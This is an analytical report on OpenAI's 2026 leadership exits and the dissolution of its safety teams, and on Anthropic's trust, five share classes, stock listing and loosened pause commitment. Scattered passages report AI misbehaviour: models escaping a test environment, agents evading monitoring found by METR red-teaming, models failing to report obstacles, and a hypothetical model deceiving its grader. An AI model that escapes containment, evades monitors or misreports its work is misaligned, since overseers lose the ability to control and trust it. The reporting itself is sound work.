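Axios quoted a source who described the August exits as "a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". Another source said Brockman was in "founder mode", meeting customers and teams far more often than before. The first description fits the report that Brockman dismissed Dresser, and perhaps Lightcap's loss of his old job. It does not fit Simo or Rouch, who were ill, and nobody has published evidence that Weil, Peebles, Narayanan or Malone had performed badly. The description also benefits the remaining leaders, because it makes the departures look like an improvement.

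The evidence for burnout is even less direct. The Next Web suggested that people who endure such intense work tend to leave once they own their shares outright. A former employee told the Financial Times that competition between labs had become "a crazy, cut-throat race". Both are reasonable descriptions of the industry, but neither explains why any particular executive left. Long hours may also make it harder to keep working while ill, although neither Simo nor Rouch is known to have blamed her work.

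Preparation for a stock-market listing explains more of the timing. Companies often replace executives before they sell shares, because investors want experienced leaders who will stay. People who study listings told Field that this was normal, but that so many exits so quickly were unusual and could look bad. She suggested that OpenAI might also be reducing its salary costs. Even if eight executives each cost $10 million a year, their departure would save only $80 million, less than 0.2% of the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI was on track to spend beyond its income in 2026.

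Revenue was a stronger reason for OpenAI to change. In April The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $30 billion. OpenAI had earned $13.1 billion in 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year and Anthropic was growing fast. In August the Wall Street Journal provided a better comparison, reporting that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was lower than Anthropic's. Anthropic sold mostly to businesses, the market that Dresser was supposed to win.

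Replacing executives did not quickly solve the problem. *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarised reports from early December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $50 billion. That was almost four times its 2025 revenue, but it had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. The Wall Street Journal blamed a lukewarm response to GPT-6.2, but that can explain only part of the shortfall, because growth had already stalled in October and the model came out in mid-November. Rajic had been in his job for only a few months, too little time to judge whether he was a better choice than Dresser.

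The new estimate of OpenAI's cash burn for 2026 was 80% higher than the $25 billion the company had expected in February. Advertising, which the code red had delayed, brought in $8.2 million on 30 November. Friar multiplied that by 365 for an annual rate of $3 billion, but cautioned that it would take time to reach that rate steadily because the day was Cyber Monday, a peak for online shopping.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, and Friar told staff in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. But Altman said in September that 2026 would be an ill-advised time to go public. Anthropic completed its listing in November, so investors could soon compare the two companies' published accounts. On 3 December Brockman urged employees to "lean into the pressures" of running a disciplined business. Before OpenAI can list, it will have to publish a prospectus describing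 its compute commitments and the risk of losing key people, including the president, who now runs most of its daily operations.

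## 2024–2026: OpenAI's safety teams are dissolved

From May 2024, OpenAI dissolved three of its safety teams, and in the summer of 2026 it left a fourth without a head of its own. Each time, it moved duties into other groups. It did not rebuild the teams, though it named a new revenue chief as soon as it lost Denise Dresser in August 2026. OpenAI says moving the safety work into other groups gives safety researchers more influence over its models, while critics say it takes away their independence.

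### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and the usual method depended on people rating a model's answers. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that this method would fail once models became much more intelligent than the people supervising them.

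The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of compute to have it do most of the remaining work. To train it on tasks too hard for people to judge, the team would use other AI systems to help evaluate its work. The team would then search the automated researcher for harmful behaviour and examine its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI set a four-year deadline for the work.

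This plan needed a lot of processors, and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" limited the pledge to a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding anything it bought later. Suppose the company had secured 100,000 processor-years by then. It would owe 20,000 processor-years, or 5,000 processors running for four years. Those 5,000 would be 20% of the total if OpenAI ran 25,000 processors in the first year, but 2.5% if it ran 200,000 in the fourth.

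OpenAI did not say how it would spread the compute over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to the Superalignment team alone. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work towards the 20%. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

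All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to a fifth. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the team when OpenAI refused its requests for extra capacity, and Murati was among the executives involved in those decisions. The team got about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation.

That number could be a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or of what it was using at the time. The team lasted a little over ten of the promised 48 months, so an even schedule would have given it about 4% of the July 2023 total. If the number is a share of that total, the team got roughly a quarter to half of what was due. OpenAI could say that it had planned to provide most of the compute later, but it dissolved the team long before then.

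### How Superalignment ended

Sutskever, who had stopped working at OpenAI after voting to dismiss Altman, formally left in May 2024. Leike resigned a few days later. OpenAI then told the remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute, which matches the accounts of Kahn's sources. His parting words to colleagues, quoted by Goldman (2024), were more hopeful. He asked them to act with "the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" and said he was counting on them to change the culture.

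Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work. But they wanted to put much more emphasis on testing models already in development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. They also called for "harmony of safety and capabilities", an early version of the argument for integration that OpenAI would make in 2026. Superalignment had existed to study systems that nobody had yet built, and a group responsible for the next model has much less reason to use computing power for that research.

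OpenAI had staff outside its Superalignment team who worked on the safety of current models. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, therefore overstated the team's role by describing it as the team dedicated to making sure that OpenAI's products did not destroy humanity. Many of the staff who worked on longer-term risks left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff focused on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August. His count is an estimate that depends on whose work he thought was about AGI.

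Leike joined Anthropic. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman followed him in August 2024 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*). Schulman said he wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. Unlike Leike, he did not criticise OpenAI, and he said he was confident his old teams would thrive.

### AGI Readiness loses its leader

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were prepared for more capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, had worked at OpenAI for more than six years. His teams had started the company's programme of inviting outsiders to look for weaknesses in its models. They had also led the work on its first several system cards, the reports in which OpenAI describes a model's risks and test results.

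Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI to work with fewer constraints (Fortune, 2024). In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI's publishing rules had become too restrictive for him, although he thought companies needed some rules and had helped write OpenAI's. He also wanted to be, and be seen as, less biased when he wrote about AI policy. Finally, he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

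His best-known sentence was that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, though it can sound like an accusation out of context. He considered whether the labs were on course to be ready in time a separate question. He also encouraged other people to work on safety at OpenAI. Nothing in his account suggests that OpenAI forced him out or deprived his team of compute.

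OpenAI broke up the team instead of appointing a successor. The team's economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the other researchers joined various teams. Brundage did not say who, if anyone, would take over his job of advising the board. He was working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to a new team, Mission Alignment.

### Mission Alignment

Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving. It had little in common with Superalignment, though The Next Web later called it that team's successor. OpenAI described Mission Alignment as "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission", according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. It had seven employees, far fewer than Superalignment.

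In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had transferred all seven team members to other teams. Achiam, the team's leader, stayed on as chief futurist and wrote that he would now serve the mission by examining the changes that AI and AGI would bring to the world. The team therefore did not end because its leader left. Achiam had left OpenAI by mid-August, and Axios reported his exit without giving a reason.

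The loss of a seven-person support team may have had little direct effect on the safety of OpenAI's models. But it left the projects Brundage had passed to Achiam without a team for the second time in about 16 months. OpenAI could truthfully say that both teams' work had moved elsewhere even if some projects were dropped in the second move. It has not published a list of the projects that continued.

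### Johannes Heidecke's exit

Safety Systems worked on the models that OpenAI was preparing to release. Johannes Heidecke joined the company in 2021 and took charge of the group in 2024. His responsibilities included alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities.

In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Chen wrote that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

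The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* placed the reorganisation before Heidecke's exit in one passage and after it in another. The order matters because he might have resigned over the loss of a separate organisation, or Chen might have reorganised because the post was about to become vacant. The article quoted no explanation from Heidecke. It also said that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. If so, either the first attempt had not achieved what the company wanted or OpenAI had separated safety from research again in the meantime.

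Other safety staff left around the same time. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. That summer, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and reached outside systems. Axios, citing Wired, reported that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization" at the time.

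### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to work out whether its models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to design safeguards. OpenAI moved the team's first leader, Aleksander Mądry, out of the post in July 2024, and by 2025 it had spread preparedness work across several teams.

On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for catastrophic AI risks at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate risk areas, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI called the change part of a "streamlining process" before its stock-market listing. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said the change would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model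 development".

OpenAI denied the report the next day. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the original claim and said that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

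Both sides accept that different leaders are responsible for different risks, but they mainly disagree about whether those leaders still form a team. Losing a dedicated head matters more than whether the group is called a team. Constantin argued that no single team now "holds the whole picture". Jain can still combine the findings, but she must do so alongside the rest of OpenAI's safety work. This could be a problem when risks add up. A model might fall just short of the danger thresholds for both hacking and improving itself, and still be more dangerous than either result suggests.

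### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led transparency work on the safety team and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* reports that he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them.

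Robinson announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), by releasing models, finding their faults and improving the safeguards. Robinson thought this approach had worked for earlier models but was bound to produce regular failures, which would become more serious as the models became more powerful. He described a recent training run in which a monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and someone ended the run by hand two and a half hours later.

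Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wanted AI labs to operate like nuclear plants, which have several layers of protection so that one person's mistake should not cause a meltdown. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. He also wanted labs, before building much stronger models, to find a way to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. He expected pressure for these changes to come from outside the companies.

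In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Simon (2026) reports that Robinson told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). This does not really answer his complaint about the pace of launches and the attitudes behind it, because a company can add safeguards every month and still move too fast for staff to think about larger changes.

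Few people knew OpenAI's published safety evidence better than Robinson, so his criticism deserves considerable weight. But it is weak evidence about the July reorganisation, because he worked under the new structure for less than three months and the habits he described went back years. As late as 10 September he was advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency.

### More influence or less independence

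Whether integration helps depends on when a problem appears. Suppose a lab trains a model from January to June. In February, a safety researcher on the training team notices that the model is learning to deceive the software that grades its answers, and she fixes the training data within a week. A separate safety team that first saw the model in June could only delay the launch or accept the fault. In this case, Chen is right, and integration makes the model safer.

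Now suppose the fault appears a week before launch and would take two months to fix. The researcher reports to an executive whose own success depends on releasing the model on time. She may still object, but her manager has a reason to find the fault tolerable. As the critics point out, the head of a separate team would not have this conflict. A lab could address both cases by placing most safety researchers in model development and keeping a small independent group to review launches.

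OpenAI's earlier teams were less independent than their names suggested. Superalignment, for example, depended on research managers for its processors. A separate team needs its own budget, or at least someone with authority to defend it. No reporting line could guarantee that management would listen to a team's advice. In 2023 a commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring* asked whether senior management would listen if the team advised OpenAI to stop AGI research.

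The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a launch, and it is separate from the research organisation. Wallstreetcn reported that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and this committee on 9 September 2026. He had warned of a serious risk of people permanently losing control of AI in the very near future. His expertise should make the committee harder to mislead, but it still depends on staff to report problems, much as the 2023 board depended on Altman. If staff can reach the committee only through the head of research and safety, its members may never hear a serious objection.

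Altman's views also affect which safety research survives. He told The New Yorker that he did not feel much affinity with traditional AI safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* treated this remark as the reason many researchers left. Altman said OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". His views plausibly explain why OpenAI kept testing its current models but lost a large team devoted to superintelligence. They cannot explain every departure, since Brundage mainly wanted more freedom to publish.

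### Signs that outsiders can check

OpenAI continued to publish test results after it reorganised its safety teams. In November 2026, its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. A company that had stopped caring about its safety reports would probably have left out the second result. Readers cannot tell which tests OpenAI ran but did not publish.

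Under the new structure, OpenAI also rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. The UK AI Security Institute supported that rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). The models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although the institute had turned off their safeguards and the network had no active defenders.

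The rating is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that safety staff inside research would play down every danger. But it is a fairly easy test of the safety staff's independence. A government institute could check the result, so a low rating would soon have embarrassed OpenAI. A "Critical" rating is also good advertising to customers who want cybersecurity tools, and it did not stop OpenAI from releasing either model. A better test would be an unwelcome rating for a risk that nobody outside the company could measure.

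Delays and restrictions are harder to interpret. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 at the US government's request, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of model licensing. The News International reported that OpenAI paused training around the time Robinson resigned. The pause shows that somebody could stop expensive work, but not whether safety staff made the decision or executives acted because of public pressure.

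OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents did improve. In October 2026, the independent evaluation group METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which describes the system as of 21 July. METR found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Integration may have made that change easier, but the summer's incident and METR's findings gave OpenAI strong reasons to make it however its safety teams were organized.

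OpenAI does not publish the most useful evidence, including how much compute each safety group receives, how many people work on safety full time, and how often they recommend a delay and are overruled. Staff numbers could mislead, because a researcher who moves into model development might spend all her time on safety or almost none. A drop in requested delays after July 2026 would also be ambiguous, because safety researchers might be fixing problems earlier, as Chen hoped, or might have stopped asking.

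## 2021–2026: Anthropic's trust, safety policy and stock-market listing

Several of the safety researchers who left OpenAI joined Anthropic, whose leadership had been far more stable. All seven founders still worked there when the company filed to list its shares in October 2026, more than five years after its founding, whereas xAI lost 11 of its 12 founders in under three years. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) names Anthropic's seven as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked there since January 2021, is often called a co-founder too, but he has no part in the founders' voting control.

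If labs abandon their commitments mainly because the people who made them leave, Anthropic should have kept its own. It also set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders meant to hold it to its mission.

### What the trustees can and cannot do

Anthropic's founders included an early version of the trust in the documents for their first funding round in 2021. Anthropic published the finished design in 2023. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company would choose a growing number of its directors, reaching a majority within four years.

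Anthropic's argument for the trust began with the general public, which cannot negotiate with an AI lab or go elsewhere as customers and suppliers can, even if the lab's models endanger it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form that lets directors consider the public's interests but gives them little reason to put the public first when doing so costs money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), in which the trust's outside lawyers explain the design, calls adding the trust to this corporate form Anthropic's main innovation. The trust works through a special class of shares, Class T, which carries the right to elect certain directors but no right to profits.

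The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, although Anthropic's board chose the original five. They have a legal duty to use their powers so that the company balances profit with its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's lasting benefit.

In 2023 Anthropic said it did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The 2026 filing went further and gave the trustees no authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The founders designed the trust for rare, extreme decisions, such as whether to test a model thoroughly for catastrophic risks when a rival is about to release its own.

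Anthropic must warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. The pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but a right to be warned is weaker than a veto. To stop a model's release, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had appointed, and the model could be released before they did so.

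### How the trust gained a majority, and lost it

The trust's power over the board grew slowly. An undated article in The Information described a period when the trust controlled one of five seats. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority, well before the deadline of September 2027. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, nevertheless answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust elected a majority.

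By early October the trust's directors did not hold a majority of the board. The trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but one of its directors, the software executive Jay Kreps, had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. Its remaining directors were Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell. The other three board members were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom holders of preferred shares had elected. If the six split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally cast the deciding vote, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted him.

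Turnover has been far higher among the trustees than among the founders. Of the original five trustees, only Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative remained when Lichtenberg listed the members in October 2026. The other members at that time were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

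Anthropic still describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, but Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke are better known for global health, national security and economics, and Stubbs for astronomy. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Technical expertise matters most in a dispute over a model's dangers, because trustees who cannot assess the evidence have to rely on the company's staff. Bernanke may still be better than an alignment researcher at recognising when a board is deceiving itself.

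### Five classes of shares

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft of its listing papers on 1 June 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* later reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve special voting rights for its founders. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

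| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
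| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share must carry 50.1% of the total votes, so its number of votes is not fixed. If the Class A shares carry 1,000 million votes, the Class F share gets 1,000 million × 0.501 ÷ 0.499, or about 1,004 million, and the founders win by about 4 million votes even if every other shareholder opposes them. If Anthropic then issues another 1,000 million Class A shares, the founders' single share rises to about 2,008 million votes and they keep their majority. Anthropic's founders therefore cannot lose control by selling or donating too many shares, as founders can under an ordinary two-class structure.

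That feature suits the founders, who each hold about 240 million Class A shares and have pledged to donate 80% of their stakes. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company. After the donations, they would own about 2% but still cast 50.1% of the vote.

The trust elects most of the directors, and the founders' vote decides who fills the remaining seats. Public shareholders therefore cannot decide the election of any director as long as four of the seven founders agree. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so other shareholders decide who fills those seats.

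The founders' power ends all at once when the Class F share expires, which happens once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days. According to Popular AI, a majority of the continuing founders decides how the share votes, which would let two people control the vote once only three founders remained. After the share expires, Class A holders would decide general matters and elect the minority of the board. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually. Until then, the founders limit what the trust can do in a serious dispute.

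### Who can overrule the trust

From the beginning, Anthropic let shareholders change or end the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed. The company called these rules a "failsafe", because the trust was an experiment and its designers might have made mistakes. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power.

For years outsiders did not know how large a majority shareholders needed to override the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Later reports put the final threshold at 85%. But that figure dates from before the listing, when the founders had no special share and the trust's opponents would mostly have been venture capitalists and other private investors.

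According to Mowshowitz, the rules described in the October filing let the founders and employees together overrule the trust. That is why employees need a separate class of votes. The old percentage is also now a poor guide to how secure the trust is, because the outcome depends on who votes. Public investors cannot outvote the founders even if all of them agree, so a fund manager who thinks the trust is costing her money has no obvious way to end it.

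Suppose four directors appointed by the trust conclude that Dario Amodei has misled them about a dangerous model and dismiss him. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse such a decision in 2023, but Anthropic's employees could help the founders reverse it by voting. They might side with the trust, especially since many joined because of the company's mission. But they would also own valuable shares, and most would know the founders much better than they know the trustees.

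Anthropic's removal clause probably discourages the trustees from extreme decisions, as Fried and Reiter hoped, but it gives the power of removal to the people whom the trustees are supposed to check. Although the trust is well protected from stock-market investors, it has little protection from Anthropic itself.

Anthropic had still not published the agreement that governs the trust when loops wrote in October. After searching Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its public founding document, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust, so the override mechanism had to be in the unpublished agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might oblige the trust to appoint directors in particular ways. Anthropic could have answered much of the criticism by publishing both agreements.

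### The listing on 19 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) that the company raised $81.3 billion, the most in any stock-market listing, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June. At the issue price of $83, that is about 980 million shares, or roughly 6% of the company.

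The shares opened at $111.50, fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The closing price was 17% above the issue price but 13% below the opening price. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, so the weak market may explain part of the decline.

News outlets disagreed about what Anthropic was worth. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a closing price of $97, which implies about 13.4 billion shares. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives a value above $2 trillion at the opening price, which implies at least 17.9 billion shares. The outlets probably counted different shares, for example by including or leaving out those that employees had not yet received. Lichtenberg's report that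 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company implies a total of roughly 17 billion and a closing value of about $1.65 trillion.

Those 846.8 million shares belong to a fund that Anthropic created a month before the listing. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund may make large donations or directly pay groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. At the closing price the fund held about $82 billion, slightly more than the listing raised. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the fund gives no outsider any power over the company. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a 26% stake in OpenAI, is a separate charity that also appoints OpenAI's directors.

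Anthropic defended the founders' voting control by describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a draft of the filing quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Wise objected that public shareholders have to take this on faith. The company can reasonably answer that investors knew the terms and could decline to buy. That answer is weaker for the public, which bears the risks of AI whether or not it buys shares and depends on the founders' judgement as long as they can overrule the trust.

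Founder control protects Anthropic from market pressure to release a profitable model, because investors who objected to a delay could only sell their shares. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts with profit. Share classes can leave founders free to keep such a commitment but cannot ensure that they will want to.

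### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic made its best-known commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework it first published in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model that could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, needed stronger protection against theft and misuse. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became more capable before the safeguards were ready.

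The company kept to this system in May 2025, when it applied the third level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Doing so required money and effort but not a long pause, so it was only a mild test of the promise.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The main change was to the conditions for stopping, which had already loosened once.

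| Version | When Anthropic would stop or delay | What rivals' behaviour could change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | When its models outgrew the required safeguards | It might loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe |
| October 2024 | When neither the required safeguards nor equivalent temporary ones were possible | It might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed the same threshold without comparable protection |
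| February 2026 | When its leaders thought it was ahead of its rivals and the risk of catastrophe was significant | It would not necessarily stop if competitors were level or ahead |

A model might turn out to be able to help design a biological weapon when Anthropic's security is six months from ready and two rivals have similar models. The 2023 text would have required Anthropic to stop until its security caught up. The 2024 text would have let it look for a temporary substitute, or lower its own standard if its rivals had released their models without proper protection and it openly acknowledged the danger. The 2026 text does not require Anthropic to stop if its leaders decide that it has no significant lead.

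The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish a plan for improving its safety measures and to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Readers can learn more from a detailed risk report than from a statement that a model is at a certain level. But the reports don't oblige the company to act on the dangers they describe, as the old promise did.

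Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer study the best models or influence other companies. Kaplan, who is also Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time in February 2026 that stopping alone would not help anyone. The company also gave practical reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the strongest security measures would probably need a government's help. In 2023 it had hoped that governments would turn policies like its own into law, but that had mostly not happened.

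These are serious reasons, and the competitive one is partly correct. A pause by one of four similar labs might delay the most capable models by only a few weeks. But every lab can reason this way. If four labs within months of one another each promise to stop only when they are clearly ahead, none will have to stop, even if all four think the risk is too high. The old promise at least showed rivals and governments that one lab was willing to accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety before anyone else did. It could also have helped a wider agreement, because the other labs have less reason to fear being overtaken by a company that has promised to stop.

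Chris Painter, policy director of the evaluation group METR, told Time that he welcomed more reporting but feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that would set off an alarm. His point also applies to Anthropic's history, since each of the three versions gave competition a larger role and no single revision removed the promise completely.

The same leaders who made the promise later loosened it. The trust could not stop them, because the policy required the board to get the trustees' advice on changes, not their consent. The revision also came about seven weeks before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board. It is unclear whether an earlier majority would have made a difference, since neither the trustees nor the directors they appointed are known to have opposed the change.

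Money may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic did not urgently need it. Mowshowitz found that by October the company had $131 billion in hand, and that it had taken in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year. It could have survived a pause of several months. A longer one would have been much more expensive, because the company would have had to keep paying for the compute it had committed to buy while losing customers to rivals.

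Anthropic kept other commitments under pressure. In the same week as the policy change, it refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Google had withdrawn its own weapons pledge a year earlier. Anthropic's founders were evidently willing to lose business for some principles. An outsider cannot easily tell whether they dropped the pause because they no longer believed it would make the world safer, or because they had persuaded themselves of this when keeping it became expensive.

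### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, because of the concern that models could improve faster than people can test them. The March 2025 version required such a model to have at least enough security to keep a hostile state from stealing it.

On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data that Anthropic had given it. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. It also thought that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it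 could help other developers move faster.

Five days later, in an amended filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The policy counts either kind of evidence. The distinction is convenient for a company about to sell shares, because it lets Anthropic admit meeting the threshold without agreeing that its present models already have this effect. But the admission still warned investors before the risk was certain.

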